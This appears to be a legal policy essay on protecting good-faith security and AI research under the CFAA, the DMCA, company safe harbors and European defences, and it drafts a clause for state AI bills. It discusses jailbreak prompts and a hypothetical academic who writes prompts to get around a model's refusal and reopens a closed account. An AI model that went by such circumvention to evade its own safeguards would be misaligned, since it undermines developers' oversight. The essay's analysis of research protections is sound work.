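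The definition is useful mainly because it does not require the owner's permission, and a researcher with permission rarely needs protection. It also doesn't require her to tell the owner about the flaw, and it sets no limit on how much data she may copy to prove the flaw is real. The condition about harm concerns how she designed the test, so a careful test that crashed a server by accident could still qualify. The word "solely" seems too strict. Many researchers also want a reward, a publication or a job, and a hostile prosecutor could argue that any of these disqualified them.

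Companies that borrow the definition can narrow it. IBM's safe harbor policy (2025) uses almost the same words but adds that researchers must also avoid harming IBM.

The largest omission is AI testing that has nothing to do with security. Suppose a researcher gives a hiring model pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name, and finds that it gives lower scores to those with women's names. Few people would call this serious defect a "security flaw", because nobody can use it to break in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy gives other examples, including inaccuracy, toxic output and fake intimate images. The condition about using the results also fits this kind of testing badly, because it refers to the safety of people who use a service, and a job applicant may never have used the model that rejected her.

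A jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, is harder to classify. It looks like a security flaw if it makes the model write working malware, and much less like one if it makes the model tell racist jokes.

HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, asked the Justice Department to explain how its policy applies to AI. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". In 2024 the department said it was exploring protections for people who report AI flaws, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, but the policy still carries its 2022 date and does not mention AI.

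### Five kinds of protection

The table compares several ways a legislature, an agency or a company can protect this research. It covers American law, except for the statutory defence, which European governments have developed further.

| Protection | Whom it binds | Who must prove what | Effect on civil suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging policy | Federal prosecutors, but no defendant can enforce it | Nobody has to prove good faith in court; prosecutors judge the evidence themselves | None |
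| Company's promise | The company that makes it | The researcher would probably have to show that she kept to its conditions | Stops suits by that company |
| Copyright exemption | Anyone bringing a case over a broken digital lock | The researcher would probably have to show that the exemption applies | Stops claims about digital locks only |
| Statutory defence | Prosecutors and courts | The statute decides; often the defendant must at least produce some evidence | Stops them only if the statute extends to them |
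| Element of the offence | Prosecutors, courts and anyone suing under the CFAA | The prosecutor must prove it beyond reasonable doubt | Stops suits under the CFAA, but not for breach of contract |

### Promises by prosecutors and companies

The Department of Justice tells prosecutors they "should decline prosecution" if the available evidence shows that the defendant did, and intended to do, good-faith security research. This is the last of eight factors for deciding whether a case serves the department's goals, but it is worded more firmly than the others. Prosecutors must also consult the department's computer crime section before charging anyone under the Act, which makes an unusual prosecution less likely.

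The policy also protects people who may not meet the definition. It bars prosecutors from bringing a case merely because someone created fictional accounts on a hiring website. The professors in *Sandvig*, who planned to test job sites for discrimination, would therefore probably be safe today even if their work did not count as security research.

But the Justice Department can rewrite the policy without asking Congress, and a defendant can't ask a judge to dismiss a case because a prosecutor ignored it. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ’s Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) warns that a prosecutor may see the facts differently from even the best-intentioned researcher. The law firm also thinks one exception may conflict with the reasoning in *Van Buren*, because it lets prosecutors rely on a contract or policy that bars someone from particular files in all circumstances. In footnote 8 of that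 decision, the Supreme Court left open whether limits in contracts or policies count, so the department has in effect chosen an answer.

A company can give researchers more protection than prosecutors can because it owns the computer and can authorize the research. HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January 2026. A company that adopts it promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support researchers if a third party makes a claim over authorized work. HackerOne says the safe harbor covers research into unintended outputs and ways around a model's safeguards, which fills much of the gap in the Justice Department's definition.

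Such a promise may also prevent a prosecution, because a prosecutor would struggle to prove that access was "without authorization" if the owner had authorized the research. The promise would then narrow what the Act makes criminal, whereas employers' handbooks once widened it by defining what staff could do.

HackerOne's AI safe harbor applies only if a company adopts it, whereas its older one for conventional security research applies to new programmes by default. The AI safe harbor covers only systems that the company owns or controls, and adopting it doesn't add any system to the programme's scope. A company can't withdraw protection retroactively or decide alone that a researcher acted in bad faith. If the two sides disagree, HackerOne tells them to look to best practices, but it doesn't name anyone to settle the dispute.

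In a broader 2024 proposal, Longpre and colleagues had asked AI developers to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Because a developer might use suspensions to silence critics, they suggested that universities or other outside bodies could vouch for researchers, or that developers could offer a transparent appeal. They also broadened good-faith research to include drawing out any behaviour that a company's usage policy normally forbids. That covers tests for bias, but it makes the protection depend heavily on whether the researcher is acting in good faith.

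Their review of seven developers' policies found that the existing legal protections mostly concerned conventional security. A year later, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. The group's other 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed standard flaw reports and a way to send them to every developer concerned, since a prompt that defeats one company's model may also defeat its competitors'. HackerOne lists that paper among the recommendations behind its framework.

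Developers' own rules had changed only modestly by early 2026. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI chose outside testers through an application process, commissioned their work, and ran a separate programme for research on safety and misuse. Anthropic's policy covered testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability. It also required researchers to give notice before publishing anything, which Anthropic said was only to coordinate the timing. HackerOne names Anthropic as a customer, but that doesn't show Anthropic has adopted the AI safe harbor.

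### The copyright exemption

The DMCA's ban on breaking digital locks has an exemption for good-faith security research. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* points out that the exemption expressly excludes protection under other laws, including the CFAA. A researcher could therefore break a device's encryption under the exemption and still face a hacking charge for what she did next.

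The Copyright Office reviews exemptions every three years. In the round that ended in 2024, AI researchers asked for one to cover tests of whether AI systems are trustworthy. The Justice Department and some members of Congress also called for legal protections for AI research. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, refused. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, whose account favours the campaigners, the refusal was partly good news because the Copyright Office explained that three common methods do not by themselves break the DMCA's ban: using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a suspension, and getting round limits on how fast a user can send requests.

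A researcher who receives a legal threat under the DMCA can now quote that explanation. It is weaker than an exemption, because a court could disagree with it, and it does not cover other methods. Someone who breaks encryption to test whether a model discriminates probably still violates the ban, although she could legally break the same encryption to look for a security flaw.

In the current review, petitions were due on August 24, 2026, and comments on renewing the security exemption were due on September 28. disclose.io urged researchers who use AI models to say so in their comments, because the Register decides only on the written record. Defending the exemption every three years is tiresome for researchers, but it also gives them a regular chance to correct the definition, which they have never had with the CFAA's definitions.

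### Defences in Portugal and Britain

A statutory defence excuses someone whose conduct would otherwise be a crime. Portugal created one in Decree-Law 125/2025, which took effect on 3 April 2026, according to the law firm ECIJA's *New Cybersecurity Legal Framework comes into force in Portugal* (2026). To qualify, researchers must act only to find vulnerabilities, use proportionate methods and immediately report what they find. They may not disrupt a service, steal passwords, install malware or trick people into giving them access. Within ten days of the owner fixing the flaw, they must delete any data they obtained.

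These conditions describe what careful researchers do, so researchers can mostly tell in advance whether they are complying. Some conditions still cause problems, because researchers may not know when the owner has fixed the flaw, and the data they have to delete might be their best evidence that they copied very little.

Summaries of the decree also differ on two of its conditions. Woolslayer (2025), in *A Safer Future for Security Research*, writes that the researcher must not seek "improper" financial gain and must notify the national cybersecurity authority. Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* describes a ban on acting for any economic advantage and a duty to notify the data protection regulator. A researcher who hopes for a bug bounty would need to read the decree itself.

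Britain's proposal is much narrower. Security Minister Dan Jarvis promised in December 2025 to add a defence to the Computer Misuse Act. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports the details, which came from people the government had briefed by May 2026. The defence would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems, and the researcher would have to stop as soon as she identified a vulnerability. She could not check that it was real, although system owners often want proof before they act. She would also have to be a British national with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council, which about 300 people hold in a sector that employs nearly 70,000.

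She would also have to run the test herself. A senior tester who directs junior colleagues or automated tools would fall outside the defence, and the proposal did not cover AI agents. In summer 2026 the reform was still waiting for a National Security Bill, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform*. The Home Office has said it is refining its plans.

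Germany's justice ministry published a draft law in November 2024 to protect people who report flaws in good faith. In August 2026, Latvia consulted on a defence that depends on the outcome of the research rather than the researcher's intent. Outcomes are easier to judge than intent, but this approach would expose careful researchers to liability if their work went wrong.

### Making the prosecutor prove it

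A legislature can instead write the protection into the definition of the offence. Congress could amend § 1030(a)(2) to require prosecutors to prove that the defendant was not doing good-faith research. Because a plaintiff can sue under § 1030(g) only over a violation of the Act, the change would also block many civil suits.

Another possible element of the offense is an intent to cause harm or make a dishonest profit. This is easier for a jury to understand than the absence of research. But the Act should cover a man who guesses his ex-wife's password and reads her email out of curiosity, and this element would excuse him.

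Requiring proof of bad faith has a drawback too: prosecutors would have to address it in every case, even when nobody had suggested that the defendant was a researcher. A sensible compromise is a defence that applies once the defendant points to some real evidence of good-faith research, such as a report he sent to the owner. The prosecutor would then have to disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt, so the researcher would not have to prove his own motives.

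### Three researchers

Suppose a bank hires a tester to attack its mobile app. She hardly needs these protections while she stays within the contract, because the bank has consented. She faces legal risk if the app leads her into the computers of a cloud company that has not. A prosecutor would probably decline the case, but the bank's promise does not bind the cloud company. The copyright exemption could help if she had to break the app's encryption. In Portugal, her fee might count against her, depending on which account of the financial condition is right. The British proposal would not help once she went beyond scanning. If a prosecutor had to disprove good faith, she would have a strong defence.

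An independent researcher notices that a hospital's booking website puts a patient number in the web address. He changes one digit, sees a stranger's appointment, stops, and tells the hospital that evening. This resembles what Auernheimer and Spitler did to AT&T, except that he looks at only one record and reports the flaw to the hospital. American prosecutors should decline to charge him. The hospital could still sue him for the cost of its investigation, unless it had promised not to. He doesn't break a digital lock, so the copyright exemption is irrelevant.

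Britain's proposed defence would not protect this independent researcher, because he has no accreditation and did more than scan. Portugal's law seems meant for researchers like him, but it may not protect him either, because Infosecurity Magazine reports that researchers must not violate personal data, and an appointment is personal data. An element of the offence that prosecutors must prove would help him more than anyone, because it would protect him from the hospital's CFAA claim as well as from prison.

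The last researcher is an academic who asks a commercial AI model to rank thousands of invented job applicants. The model's terms ban automated requests, and she writes prompts to get around its refusal to compare people by name. Prosecutors would not charge her for breaking the terms, and according to the Copyright Office, her prompts do not violate the DMCA. HackerOne's safe harbor would suit her best if the developer had adopted it. The Portuguese and British defenses would not cover her, because she isn't looking for a security flaw.

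The developer then emails her to say that it has closed her account and that she may not return. She opens another. The Copyright Office has said that this alone does not violate the DMCA. But under the CFAA, the Department of Justice treats someone as unauthorized once she has received and understood a clear written withdrawal of permission, much as the Ninth Circuit did in *Power Ventures*, so her new account could be evidence of a crime. Requiring proof of bad faith would protect her only if the legislature had defined research to include tests for discrimination. None of the five protections except a company's own promise would stop the developer from closing the new account too.

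### Criminals who claim good faith

The British government reportedly fears that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. A hacker caught inside a company's network could claim he was about to report the flaw he had used to get in, and police might spend months disproving it.

According to The Record, security companies reply that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive rules, and that none of these countries has reported that this makes criminals harder to prosecute. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the American protection is a policy that defendants can't enforce. The American example therefore can't show what would happen if criminals could raise a defence in court. A lack of complaints also doesn't prove that nobody has escaped conviction.

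A better reply is that researchers and criminals usually leave different evidence. The independent researcher opened one record and wrote to the hospital the same day, whereas a thief would copy the whole database, cover his tracks and look for a buyer. If a law makes the defence depend on how the defendant acted, a jury can examine more than the defendant's word.

Good faith remains hard to judge in some cases. Crowell & Moring describes programmers who prove that a cryptocurrency system has a flaw by transferring other people's money to themselves, then demand a bounty before they return it. Moving a token amount might be a reasonable demonstration, but holding the money until somebody pays looks like extortion, and a statute could treat it that way. Good faith is harder to judge when the police interrupt someone halfway through a test, before he has had a chance to report anything. A dated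 plan and a log of his commands would help an honest researcher, though a clever criminal could prepare them too.

Accreditation makes it easier to check who qualifies for protection, which may be why British officials like it. But it tests who someone is, and an accredited tester can still steal data. Jen Ellis, an adviser to the British government, told The Record that such rules would "criminalise the individual, not the act". They would also leave many of the people who find flaws unprotected. Conditions on conduct seem much better, even if a guilty person could occasionally use them to confuse a jury.

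### A research clause for AI bills

disclose.io wants each state AI bill to include one sentence on security research. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, it proposes saying that the act does not oblige developers to "restrict, refuse or monitor" the use of their models in good-faith security research, as long as the user has authority to test the systems involved. The group accepts that the bills don't require this anyway. It argues that the sentence would still give a developer's lawyers something to cite when an auditor asks why a model answers questions about hacking.

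That would plausibly help and has very little downside. But the proposal is wrong to include "monitor", because a developer that watches for signs of an attack can safely answer more questions. The developer also can't know that a use is good-faith research without learning something about it.

The sentence doesn't give a model any way to check a user's claim to have permission. It also leaves "good-faith security research" undefined, so it probably wouldn't cover tests for bias. Even if it covered them, the academic would gain nothing, because the developer's terms forbid her tests and the developer could say that she had no authority to run them. Since the sentence only limits what the act requires, a developer could also keep refusing requests and closing accounts.

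A tighter clause would deal separately with using a model to test other computers and testing the model itself:

> (1) This Act does not require a developer to refuse a request about computer security if the user gives reasonable evidence that whoever controls the computer concerned has agreed to the work. A developer that reasonably relies on such evidence does not violate this Act if the evidence proves false. (2) A developer may not sue a person, or close her account, for testing its model for security flaws, unlawful discrimination or dangerous output, even if the test breaks its terms of use. This applies only if she designs the test to avoid harm, takes no more of other people's data than she needs to demonstrate a flaw, and tells the developer about any serious flaw at least 30 days before publishing it. (3) If the person produces some evidence that she met these conditions, the developer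 must prove that she did not. (4) Clause (2) does not protect anyone who demands money for silence or attacks another person's computer without consent. A developer may suspend an account for up to 14 days to prevent serious harm if it gives written reasons.

The contracted tester could satisfy paragraph (1) by uploading her contract. Because contracts are easy to forge, a careful developer might also ask the client to place a code on its website, which would show within minutes that the client controls the site. Hugging Face's staff could have used the same method when they needed a model to analyse the attack on their own systems. Paragraph (1) permits developers to help such people but doesn't require it, since a duty to help would be hard to enforce during an emergency.

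Paragraph (2) goes much further than disclose.io's sentence, and developers would have good reason to resist it, because they would have to keep serving some people who break their rules, and a criminal could pose as an academic for a while. The short suspension limits that danger, and a developer could still filter individual answers. A legislature that found this too intrusive could drop the rule on accounts and keep the ban on lawsuits, but the academic would then lose the protection she needs most.

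The clause would not protect the independent researcher testing the hospital's website, because he has no consent to show under paragraph (1) and isn't testing a model. An AI bill is the wrong place to help him, because his risk comes from the CFAA, which only Congress can change. A state could at least add the same kind of defence to its own computer crime law, which would protect him from state prosecutors while the federal policy restrained federal ones.
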